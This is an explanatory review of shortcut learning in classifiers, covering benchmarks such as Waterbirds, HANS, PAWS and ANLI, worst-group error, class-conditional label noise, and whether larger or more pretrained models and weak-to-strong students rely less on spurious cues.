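# Shortcut reliance in weaker models and its transfer to stronger students

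## Shortcuts, counterexamples and weak labels

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to inputs, and machine learning builds one by fitting patterns in labeled examples. A shortcut, or spurious cue, is an input feature that predicts the label in most training data but does not determine it. The feature that does determine it is the core feature. In bird photographs, for example, a lake in the background makes it likely that the bird is a duck, but ducks also appear on lawns. A model that relies on the lake will do well on most pictures but fail on one of a duck on a lawn. That picture is a counterexample, an input on which the shortcut points to the wrong label.

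When one model labels the training data for another, its shortcuts can affect both models. If the labeling model recognizes ducks by the lake in the background, its labels will be wrong mostly for ducks away from water, and a more capable model trained on those labels may learn the same mistake. Most of the evidence on this comes from one kind of image task and one kind of sentence task.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the image benchmark, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto scenes from another (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo and broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so a rule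 that uses only the background is right about 95% of the time. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, which gives enough counterexamples to measure a model's accuracy on them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that three of the species labeled as waterbirds are actually landbirds, so a model that correctly classifies one of them as a landbird is marked wrong.

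The sentence task is natural language inference (NLI). A model must classify whether a premise makes a hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The usual training set, MultiNLI (MNLI), has about 393,000 sentence pairs that paid crowd workers helped to write. In MNLI, a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words usually follows from the premise. The hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", but not from "The actor was paid by the judge", although both premises contain all of its words.

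That pair comes from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, who built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around such failures. It targets three heuristics, or rules of thumb, that a model could pick up from MNLI:

| Heuristic | What a model using it assumes | Premise of a counterexample | Hypothesis that does not follow | MNLI pairs for / against |
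|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails anything built from its own words | The doctors visited the lawyer | The lawyer visited the doctors | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The senator near the lawyer danced | The lawyer danced | 1,274 / 72 |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause in its parse tree | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist | The actor slept | 1,004 / 58 |

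Every constituent is a subsequence, and every subsequence is a case of lexical overlap, so each count in the last column includes the counts below it. Of the 261 pairs that contradict the overlap rule, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis ("I don't care", "I care"). A model can fit these pairs by learning a second shortcut about negation while still relying on the overlap rule, so the 261 pairs are weaker evidence against that rule than they look. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) reports a higher count of 727 non-entailment pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, but this is still under 0.2% of the training set.

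For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates on which the rule works and five on which it fails, then generated 1,000 examples from each template, for a total of 30,000. They chose sentences that stay plausible when the nouns are swapped, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis like "the book read the student" just because it is implausible. HANS merges neutral and contradiction into a single "non-entailment" label. Half the examples are entailments, so a model that always follows the shortcut and answers "entailment" scores 50% overall, which can look like guessing. Accuracy on the non-entailment half is more informative. In *UNMASK* (2026), an ordinary fine-tuned language model scores 52% on HANS as a whole but about 10% on the lexical-overlap counterexamples.

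These benchmarks date from 2019, but newer models still have the problem. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight large language models on newly written NLI items with the nouns deleted. All eight kept more of their performance on items in MNLI's style than on items without its telltale cues.

### Groups and worst-group error

To measure reliance on a shortcut, researchers group examples by both label and cue. Each group is a pair $g = (y, a)$, where $y$ is the label and $a$ is the value of the cue. Waterbirds has four groups. The shortcut agrees with the label in the two majority groups, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, but not in the two minority groups. Sagawa and colleagues also split MNLI in the same way, using its three labels and whether the hypothesis contains a word such as "never" or "nothing", which tends to go with contradiction.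 This gave them six groups.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, write the worst-group error of a model $w$ as

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}}(w) = \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y \mid g}\big[\ell_{0\text{-}1}(w;(x,y))\big],$$

where $\ell_{0\text{-}1}$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In words: take the share of wrong answers in each group and keep the largest. Worst-group accuracy is one minus this. The background-only rule for Waterbirds shows how far it can drift from the average. On data with the training set's 95/5 split, the rule errs on 5% of images, and its worst-group error is 100%.

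Ordinary training does little to prevent that outcome, because it minimizes the average loss over all training examples (the textbook name is empirical risk minimization, or ERM):

$$\hat R_{\mathrm{ERM}}(w) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[\ell(w;(x,y))\big].$$

A group that makes up 1% of the data contributes about 1% of the terms in this average. The simplest remedy is to divide each example's loss by $\hat p_g$, the fraction of training examples in its group:

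$$\hat R_{\mathrm{reweight}}(w) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{\hat p_g}\,\ell(w;(x,y))\Big].$$

Reweighting the training examples gives every group the same total weight. The 56 waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so each gets a weight of about 86. A related method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), minimizes the loss on whichever group the model currently does worst on. Both methods require someone to know the cue in advance and record its value for every training example.

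### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Current models mostly learn in two stages. In pretraining, a model trains on a large, general dataset; a language model typically learns to predict missing or upcoming words in text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller labeled dataset for one task, such as MNLI. Much of a model's ability on the task comes from pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly has to connect that ability to the labels.

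Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what happens when a model is fine-tuned on labels from a less capable one. They did so because they expected that people will have to supervise future AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Using a small model to supervise a large one lets researchers study a similar situation now.

1. Fine-tune a weak teacher on true labels.
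2. Have the teacher label a fresh set of inputs, the transfer set. Its answers, right or wrong, are the weak labels.
3. Fine-tune a strong student on the weak labels.

For comparison, Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned the same strong model on true labels. This is the clean-label baseline, and they treat its accuracy as the ceiling for the student. The student's accuracy minus the teacher's is the weak-to-strong gain. Performance gap recovered (PGR) expresses the gain as a share of what was there to be gained:

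$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{teacher accuracy}}{\text{baseline accuracy} - \text{teacher accuracy}}.$$

A PGR of 1 means the student did as well as it would have with the true labels, and 0 means it did no better than its teacher. In one of their image experiments, the teacher scored 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the baseline 74.9%, so the student recovered 7.6 of 18.3 points, a PGR of 41.5%. In regression, the prediction is a number and "accuracy" has no obvious meaning, so work on regression uses errors instead and reverses the subtractions. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this version.

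The clean-label baseline also helps show where a student's shortcut came from. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, describe two possible sources. The teacher may have learned the shortcut from its own labeled data and passed it on through the weak labels. Or the transfer set may contain few minority examples, in which case a student could learn the shortcut even from perfect labels. A student that fails on waterbirds in forests may therefore not have learned the shortcut from its teacher. Strictly speaking, shortcut inheritance is only the extra error on counterexamples, relative to the clean-label baseline on the same inputs, that the student makes because its teacher's labels followed the shortcut.

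### What makes a model weak

"Weak" can mean several things in this literature, and studies tend to vary more than one at once. Tu and colleagues' comparison is useful because it separates some of them. They fine-tuned two versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, that differ in size (110 million and 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network) but were pretrained on the same 16 gigabytes of text. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained on about 160 gigabytes. And they trained one copy of the smaller BERT from random starting values, with no pretraining.

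Burns and colleagues rank their models by pretraining compute, which spans seven orders of magnitude. Theoretical papers define strength in other ways. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), strength is the number of neurons. Liu and colleagues define it by the quality of the features that a model brings from pretraining. Both of their models can represent the core feature exactly, so either could in principle learn the task perfectly. But the weak model's features mix the core feature with many directions that encode an example's group, while the strong model's mix it with fewer. The weak model therefore has more coefficients to estimate and needs more labeled examples to estimate them accurately.

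In their 2020 Waterbirds experiment, Sagawa and colleagues took image features from one fixed pretrained network and varied only the size of the classifier on top, from 1 to 10,000 random projections of those features. Every model had the same pretraining, so a larger classifier doing worse would not be evidence against a benefit from more pretraining.

### An error rate that describes nobody

Suppose a teacher labels 500 photographs of waterbirds, 475 with water backgrounds and 25 with land backgrounds. It mislabels 5% of the water photographs and 40% of the land photographs. The 40% is realistic, since the average-loss model in the original Waterbirds study had the same error rate on its worst group. The expected number of wrong labels is 23.75 on water plus 10 on land, or 33.75, which is 6.75% of the class. This average is slightly above the error rate on water and far below the rate on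 land.

Much of the research on learning from faulty labels would nonetheless describe this teacher by the one number. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, set out the standard options. With $y$ the true label, $\tilde y$ the label someone observes and $x$ the input, class-conditional noise means

$$\Pr(\tilde y = j \mid y = i,\, x) = T_{ij} \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

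The chance of a wrong label depends on the true class and on nothing else in the input, so a small table $T$ of error rates describes the noise completely. Symmetric noise is the still simpler case in which every class has the same error rate and every wrong label is equally likely. Instance-dependent noise drops the restriction and lets the error rate vary with $x$. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) adopts the class-conditional assumption, describing it as standard and as effective in practice even where the noise may vary from one example to the next. For a shortcut-following teacher it goes wrong in the place that matters:

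| Waterbirds | Photographs | Teacher's expected errors | Errors expected at a flat 6.75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| On water | 475 | 23.75 | 32.1 |
| On land | 25 | 10 | 1.7 |

The totals match, but the flat rate understates the errors on land by a factor of almost six. A correction based on it would treat the teacher's labels for those photographs as far more reliable than they are. No entry in the table $T$ can capture the difference between forest and lake.

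The type of label error also affects what a student can learn. Under class-conditional noise, the background carries no information about whether a label is wrong once the true class is fixed, so using it doesn't help a student predict the weak labels. With enough data the random errors average out, because the most likely label for any waterbird is still "waterbird". With the shortcut-following teacher, moving a waterbird from water to land raises the chance of the label "landbird" from 5% to 40%. The background now helps predict the weak label even among birds of the same class, so training rewards the student for using it. Burns and colleagues compared the two situations directly, using labels of equal accuracy. Their students became much more accurate than labels with random errors, but barely more accurate than labels whose errors they could easily reproduce.

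A student may not learn its teacher's errors even when they are learnable. If the teacher mislabeled 40% of waterbirds on land at random, independent of anything else in the photographs, a student with plenty of data would learn that these birds are labeled "waterbird" 60% of the time. It would then give the more likely label and get every one right. But trained networks give the same answer to the same picture, so the teacher's ten errors depend on something in those ten pictures, perhaps a small bird against dense forest. A student sensitive to the same thing can reproduce those same errors. The small amount of data also makes the task harder, since 25 photographs may be too few for the student to separate the bird from the trees.

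None of this necessarily shows up in PGR. Suppose the clean-label baseline labels all 500 waterbirds correctly, and a student corrects all its teacher's errors on water but none of those on land. The student has removed 23.75 of the 33.75 errors on this class, which gives a PGR of about 70%, even though its PGR on the land photographs alone is zero.

### Two disputed questions

Researchers disagree about whether smaller or less pretrained models depend more on shortcuts. Tu and colleagues hold that pretraining helps, because pretrained models generalize better from the few counterexamples in their training data. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found instead that larger models had lower average error but higher worst-group error, even though the training gave extra weight to the minority groups. Researchers also disagree about whether a strong student adopts its teacher's shortcut. One argument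 that it does is that the training objective rewards the student for matching the teacher, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues warn of "systematic errors that are easy to learn", and *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) treats the inheritance of a teacher's systematic errors as a built-in defect of standard student training. The opposing argument is that a strong model already has good representations of the task from pretraining and needs the weak labels only to indicate which task is meant. Earlier results, as summarized by Li and Cai in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), allow for both outcomes, because a student inherits the components of its teacher's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. A strong pretrained model can represent the difference between a forest and a lake, for example, so it could inherit a shortcut based on that difference.

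## The case that weaker models rely more on shortcuts

A model can use a core feature only if it can detect that feature. Working out who paid whom takes some grasp of grammar, and recognizing a duck takes some grasp of its shape. The shortcuts, such as counting shared words or spotting a patch of blue, are easy to detect. On this view, a weak model follows the shortcut because it can detect little else that predicts the label. Pretraining can teach a model to detect the core feature, and a few counterexamples to the shortcut may then be enough to teach the model to use that feature.

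Stronger models make fewer errors of every kind, so a lower error rate on counterexamples does not by itself show that they rely less on the shortcut. If weaker models do rely on it more, errors on counterexamples should fall faster than errors on ordinary examples as models get stronger.

### Word overlap

The first HANS results came from models that were weak by later standards. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. Decomposable Attention (DA) ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN receives each sentence's parse tree as part of its input. The fourth was the smaller version of BERT, the only one of the four with large-scale pretraining. The last three columns give accuracy on the non-entailment examples alone, in percent:

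| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

The same models scored between 93% and 100% on the entailment examples, where the shortcut gives the right answer. People also find HANS harder than MNLI, but crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), averaging 76% overall. Three annotators with a background in linguistics averaged 97%.

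BERT did best on two of the three kinds of counterexample, which loosely fits the view that weaker models rely more on shortcuts. But BERT also differs from the other models in architecture, and McCoy and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. SPINN had the lowest MNLI accuracy of the four models, yet it got more counterexamples right than DA or ESIM, and more of the subsequence ones than BERT. So even among weak models, lower ordinary accuracy does not always mean more dependence on the shortcut.

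A missing core feature doesn't fully explain BERT's errors either. BERT was wrong on every example that swaps subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" followed by "The artist mentioned the senators". But the same pretrained model had done well in earlier tests of subject-verb agreement, which require telling a verb's subject from other nouns. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT probably had the grammatical information and that fine-tuning on MNLI did not teach it how that information bears on inference. If they are right, it would be useful to know how much pretraining a model needs before it can learn this from the few counterexamples in MNLI.

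Tu and colleagues supplied a more controlled comparison. They fine-tuned each model for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), kept the version with the best ordinary accuracy, and averaged the results over five random seeds. They did this for MNLI and also for Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a set of about 364,000 pairs of questions with labels for whether the two questions are paraphrases. PAWS is the counterpart of HANS for that second task. All scores are percentages:

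| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, no pretraining | none | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT base | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT large | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa base | 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa large | 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

HANS accuracy rises by 14.6 points from BERT base to RoBERTa large, while MNLI accuracy rises by only 4.6. Pretraining on ten times as much text at the same model size adds 11.6 points on HANS, and tripling the model size with the same text adds 8.9. With RoBERTa's pretraining, the larger size adds only 3 points. The step from no pretraining to BERT base is weaker support for the view that weaker models rely more on shortcuts, since HANS accuracy rises by 12.6 points and MNLI accuracy by 16.6.

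Comparing gains in percentage points also exaggerates the contrast, because MNLI accuracy had less room to rise. Going from BERT base to RoBERTa large removes 39% of the errors on HANS and 30% of the errors on MNLI. The somewhat larger reduction on HANS is consistent with weaker models relying more on shortcuts. However, the overall HANS score is a crude measure of that reliance, because the shortcut gives the right answer on half of the examples.

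In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) measured accuracy separately on the two halves of the lexical-overlap part of HANS. They fine-tuned each model six times with different seeds and learning rates, and reported medians. After one epoch, RoBERTa base got 9.7% of the counterexamples right and RoBERTa large got 81.4%, although their ordinary accuracy on MNLI was nearly the same, at 85.9% and 87.8%. The larger model therefore made 13% fewer errors on ordinary examples and 79% fewer on counterexamples. This is what the view predicts, and it is the best single result in its favor.

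Longer training narrowed the difference. After six epochs, the two RoBERTa models got 76.8% and 92.4% of the counterexamples right. Tu and colleagues had seen the same pattern in BERT base, whose MNLI accuracy stopped improving after about three epochs while its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. Some of a weak model's apparent dependence on shortcuts may therefore result from stopping training early, and a developer who watches only ordinary accuracy would have no reason to continue.

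However, a model can come to rely less on a shortcut without getting much better at the task. Bandel and colleagues measure reliance as accuracy on examples where the shortcut works minus accuracy on counterexamples, where it fails. For BERT base, this difference fell from 93.7 points after one epoch to 18.5 after six. Accuracy on the counterexamples rose from 3.6% to 43.5%, but accuracy on the other examples fell from 97.3% to 62.0%, so the average of the two rose only from about 50% to about 53%. BERT base had mostly stopped following the shortcut without learning what to do instead. BERT large did learn something, and its average rose from about 59% to 75%.

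Bandel and colleagues dispute the view, which they attribute to Tu and colleagues, that size helps only marginally. They may disagree partly because they used different tests. RoBERTa large averaged 96% on the lexical-overlap examples after six epochs, whereas Tu and colleagues' 77.1% covers all three heuristics. Most of that model's remaining errors probably involve subsequences and constituents. A larger model may stop treating every reordering of the same words as an entailment but still be misled when a phrase is repeated intact.

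Bandel and colleagues also investigated whether the benefit of size comes from pretraining or fine-tuning. They ranked 3,000 unseen sentences by the probability a group of language models assigned them, then measured how well small and large pretrained models predicted the words. The large models' perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 4% to 8% lower than the small models' on probable sentences and 15% to 33% lower on improbable ones. The larger models were therefore already better at unusual text before fine-tuning. This makes it plausible that they also learn more from the unusual examples in MNLI, though it doesn't show directly that one ability produces the other.

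### A paraphrase test that pretraining did not solve

Tu and colleagues' results on PAWS fit poorly with the view that weaker models rely more on shortcuts. In QQP, two questions that use the same words are usually paraphrases. PAWS contains pairs that break this rule, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". Pretraining raised accuracy on QQP by 6 to 8.5 points but had no consistent effect on PAWS accuracy. The four pretrained models scored between 36.1% and 42.6% on PAWS, against 40.6% for the model without pretraining. The best pretrained model was ahead by 2 points, about one standard deviation between runs, and BERT base was clearly behind.

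Bandel and colleagues' figures imply that somewhat more than a quarter of the PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always followed the shortcut would score around 28%. Every model in the table scored closer to that than to a good score.

Tu and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of the examples. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have more complex grammar. QQP also contains only 247 non-paraphrase pairs with identical words. To test the effect of difficulty, Tu and colleagues trained models on about 12,000 examples from each test. All of the models quickly reached 100% on HANS, but they improved slowly on PAWS and struggled to reach 90%. So a low PAWS score partly reflects how hard the core feature is to learn and how few training examples show it.

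If that defense is right, HANS is easy because its sentences come from 30 templates, while those in PAWS are varied and natural. The gains on HANS may then overstate how much pretraining reduces reliance on shortcuts in ordinary text. Bandel and colleagues found that larger models also did better on PAWS, but by much less. After six epochs, RoBERTa large got 23.9% of the counterexamples right and RoBERTa base 21.9%. For ELECTRA, another pretrained model, the figures were 42.0% for large and 35.1% for base.

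Their third task, reading comprehension, gave a result in between. They had crowd workers rewrite questions about a passage to reuse its words, which can lead a model to treat an unanswerable question as answerable. After one epoch, ELECTRA large got 71.4% of the counterexamples right and the base model 53.7%, while the two scored about the same where the overlap pointed to the right answer. The larger model's ordinary accuracy was also almost 7 points higher, so it was better at the task in general, not only at avoiding the shortcut.

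### Changes of source and adversarial examples

HANS and PAWS each target a known shortcut. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested more generally whether pretrained models cope better with unfamiliar text. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, they trained models on text from one source and tested them on text from another, using seven datasets. For example, a model might be trained on reviews of one cuisine and tested on reviews of another, or trained on experts' film reviews and tested on the public's. Pretrained models usually lost much less accuracy than older ones. When the task was to judge how similar two sentences are, the performance of an LSTM (an older type of network) fell by over 35%, while that of RoBERTa, a pretrained model, rose slightly.

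Pretraining mattered more than size in these tests. Larger versions of BERT and the related model ALBERT were no more robust than smaller ones. RoBERTa did better than BERT large, which Hendrycks and colleagues connect to its larger and more diverse pretraining data. The amount of text cannot be the whole explanation, because BERT was trained on about 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the GloVe word vectors in some of the weaker models came from about 840 billion. DistilBERT, a small model trained to reproduce BERT's outputs, was less robust than BERT.

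But text from a new source doesn't necessarily contain counterexamples to a shortcut. A review of a different cuisine can contain the usual cues, and they can still point to the right label. BERT base, trained on MNLI's telephone conversations, scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. BERT base also failed on HANS. Hendrycks and colleagues' results are good evidence that pretraining helps with new topics and styles, but only indirect evidence about shortcuts.

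*Adversarial NLI* (ANLI) instead has people look for anything a model gets wrong. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowd workers a passage and a label, and asked them to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. The workers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Other people then checked the hypotheses that fooled the model, and only examples that passed this check could enter the test set.

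The process ran for three rounds. In the first, the workers wrote examples to fool BERT large. In the second, they tried to fool several RoBERTa models also trained on the first round's data, and in the third, an even stronger set also trained on the second round's data. The table gives accuracy on each round's test set, where guessing would score 33%. SNLI is an older dataset of the same kind as MNLI, and "all" adds ANLI itself and a fact-checking dataset.

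| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| BERT | all | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 86.0 |
| XLNet | all | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 89.6 |
| RoBERTa | all | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |

BERT scores zero in the first column because the first test set consists of examples it got wrong, so RoBERTa's lead there is not a fair comparison. RoBERTa is at the same kind of disadvantage in the later rounds, where it does worse than BERT when both are trained only on SNLI and MNLI. The fairest comparison is between BERT and XLNet in rounds 2 and 3, since the workers wrote those examples against neither model. XLNet, which has a different architecture and different pretraining, led by 2.4 and 4.8 points. Those leads average 3.6 points, the same as its lead on MNLI,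 so its advantage was no larger on adversarial examples than on ordinary ones. All of these comparisons are between different kinds of model rather than different sizes of one model, so they provide little evidence about the effect of size.

The workers' success rate better supports the claim that weaker models rely more on shortcuts. In the first round, 18.3% of their attempts produced a confirmed error. In the second and third rounds, which used stronger models, the rate fell to 8.1% and 8.6%, and workers took longer to find each error. But the stronger models had also trained on adversarial data from earlier rounds, so the improvement can't be credited to pretraining alone.

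ANLI is a poor measure of reliance on any one shortcut, because the workers were free to exploit every weakness they could find. In one example, the passage contrasts melee weapons, which are for hand-to-hand combat, with ranged weapons. The hypothesis is "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the model labeled it an entailment. Word overlap may have misled the model, but getting the answer right also requires understanding the contrast and what "and" adds. Nie and colleagues hand-labeled 500 examples from each round by the kind of inference involved. On average, 58% needed outside facts or reasoning, 27% involved numbers, and 23% involved wordplay, rearranged syntax or similar tricks. An example could fall into more than one category, and the average was about 1.7. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) extended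 this kind of annotation to all three development sets to find out which kinds of inference each model fails on.

ANLI also has shortcuts. A RoBERTa model that saw only the hypotheses scored 46.3% in round 2 and 42.8% in round 3, within 3 points of a RoBERTa model that also saw the passages. Training on ANLI greatly improved RoBERTa's ANLI scores but barely changed its score on a separate test of word overlap, which went from 67.9% to 67.4%. A higher ANLI score can come from better arithmetic or more knowledge, with no change in how much the model relies on word overlap.

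### Birds and faces

Image models allow a cleaner test of size, because researchers can train one architecture at a range of sizes. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth of two families of image networks, ResNet and VGG, and the width of ResNet-18 and of MobileNet, a network designed for phones. They tested these on Waterbirds and on two tasks from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs: recognizing blond hair, with the person's sex as the shortcut, and recognizing lipstick, with earrings as the shortcut. They also varied BERT's depth and width on MNLI, where the shortcut was negation in the hypothesis. They trained every model to minimize the ordinary average loss until it fit the training data almost perfectly.

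On Waterbirds, larger pretrained models had lower worst-group error in every series. Going from an 18-layer ResNet to a 152-layer one reduced it by about 18%. Larger pretrained BERT models also had lower worst-group error on MNLI. Size made almost no difference on either CelebA task.

Pham and colleagues then repeated the ResNet and BERT series from random starting values. Without pretraining, the larger models did no better on the worst group than the smaller ones on any of the datasets. This result is important for the view because it separates a model's size from how much it learns in pretraining, which usually increase together. In these experiments, size helped only when the larger network had also learned more in pretraining.

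That may also explain the CelebA result. The image models were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs that includes dozens of kinds of birds. A larger ImageNet model probably has better features for telling birds apart, but there is less reason to expect it to have better features for hair color or lipstick. Pham and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the idea that pretraining helps when it supplies the core feature.

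Their experiments used one set of training settings for all model sizes in each series, which may suit some sizes better than others. The remaining errors were also large. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 84.6% for group DRO in earlier work by Sagawa and colleagues. A larger pretrained model helps when nobody has recorded the shortcut, but it doesn't replace methods that use such records. The direction of the trend also depends on the training method, since Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models did worse when minority examples received extra weight.

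### Backgrounds in ordinary photographs

Waterbirds has one artificial shortcut, whereas Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, studied the backgrounds that models learn to use from ordinary photographs. Their dataset, ImageNet-9, groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In one version, the new background comes from another image of the same class, and in a second, it comes from an image of a random class. Both versions have the same rough edges from cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them, which Xiao and colleagues call the background gap, isolates the effect of a misleading background. In a third version, a piece of background covers the object, and random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

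The table shows their results for five models pretrained on ImageNet, ordered from least to most accurate. All figures are percentages except the gap, which is in percentage points.

| ImageNet accuracy | Background only | Same-class background | Random background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67.9 | 15.7 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 13.6 |
| 77.2 | 11.9 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 11.9 |
| 77.6 | 17.8 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |
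| 78.5 | 20.7 | 81.7 | 73.0 | 8.7 |
| 80.0 | 20.6 | 85.4 | 77.6 | 7.8 |

More accurate models tend to lose less accuracy when the background is misleading, but they also tend to recognize more from the background alone. Both trends make sense if a better model is better at extracting every kind of information and gives the object more weight when object and background conflict. "Relying on a shortcut" can therefore mean using the background to identify objects or making mistakes when the background misleads. The claim that weaker models rely more on shortcuts is about these mistakes. A stronger model may have learned more about which backgrounds go with which objects and still be misled by them less often.

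Accuracy is only a rough guide, however. Two of the models differ by 0.4 points on ImageNet, but one has twice the background gap of the other. Pretraining data made a clearer difference. Models that Xiao and colleagues trained only on images from the nine classes had gaps of 12.6 to 22 points, compared with 6 to 13.6 for those trained on all of ImageNet. To explain the difference, they tested training on finer classes, which reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and training on more images of the same classes, which did not noticeably reduce it, so the cause remains unknown. Models also remained vulnerable to badly chosen backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a classifier name the background's class instead.

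More recently, *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested more models on a wider range of backgrounds. It pasted objects from 918 ImageNet classes onto 260 backgrounds and ranked the pairings by how much the object's class differed from the class of the image the background came from. It measured these differences using the final-layer weights of trained classifiers, which are similar for similar classes. All 35 models became less accurate as the difference grew, losing between 9 and 19 points from the closest pairings to the most distant. Accounting for differences in the objects' size, position and difficulty reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

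Bersch and colleagues' results for individual models suggest that size helps up to a point, with no benefit beyond the first step up from the smallest transformer. Averaged over several versions of the distance measure, the small Vision Transformer (a network that divides an image into square patches) lost 14.2 points, the base version 8.8 and the large version 9.4. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 lost 10.5 and 10.9. Patch size mattered about as much. A base-size transformer with patches twice as wide lost 14.0 points, almost the same as the small one. These comparisons were not designed to study size, and an improvement that seems to come from more parameters can also come from finer visual detail.

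### Small and large language models since 2025

Studies of more recent language models show a similar flattening. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), which examines accidental habits that models learn in fine-tuning, comes closest to a controlled comparison. It compares three versions of Tülu 3, a family of openly available language models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and the same fine-tuning examples. Some of those examples contained irrelevant regularities. For instance, answers in Malay and Indonesian were short, and one format for mathematical solutions appeared with questions that included a character's backstory. As the view predicts, the 8-billion-parameter model picked up these patterns most consistently, but all three models learned them to a significant degree, and there was no clear trend with size.

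Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones to spurious correlations when trained on facts about individuals. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), models with between 100 million and 1 billion parameters learned such facts from data with spurious correlations of varying strength. Stronger correlations made the models worse at recalling facts and less likely to decline questions about people absent from their training data. This size range includes BERT and RoBERTa, so the lack of benefit from scale cannot be explained by the models already being too large to show one. However, these tests measure overall recall and refusal, whereas HANS measures errors on examples where the cue misleads.

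Word overlap also still affects models much larger than BERT. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tests models including the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on inference about metaphors. Accuracy was generally higher where the premise and hypothesis shared more wording, and lower where sentences were longer. This is weaker evidence than a failure on HANS would be, because it is a correlation and paraphrases with less overlap may simply be harder.

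Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, compared models' internal representations of a sentence, a paraphrase in different words, and a third sentence that reused the original's words but changed its meaning. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, the sentence with the shared words was often closer to the original than the paraphrase was. Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions reduced these errors in the later layers but did not eliminate them. Even models of 8 and 12 billion parameters trained specifically to compare meanings had trouble when only an attribute or a relation changed, such as who did what to whom. BERT missed the same distinction on HANS. However, Rizwan and colleagues measured distances between representations rather than answers, and a model can represent two sentences as similar and still answer a question about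 them correctly.

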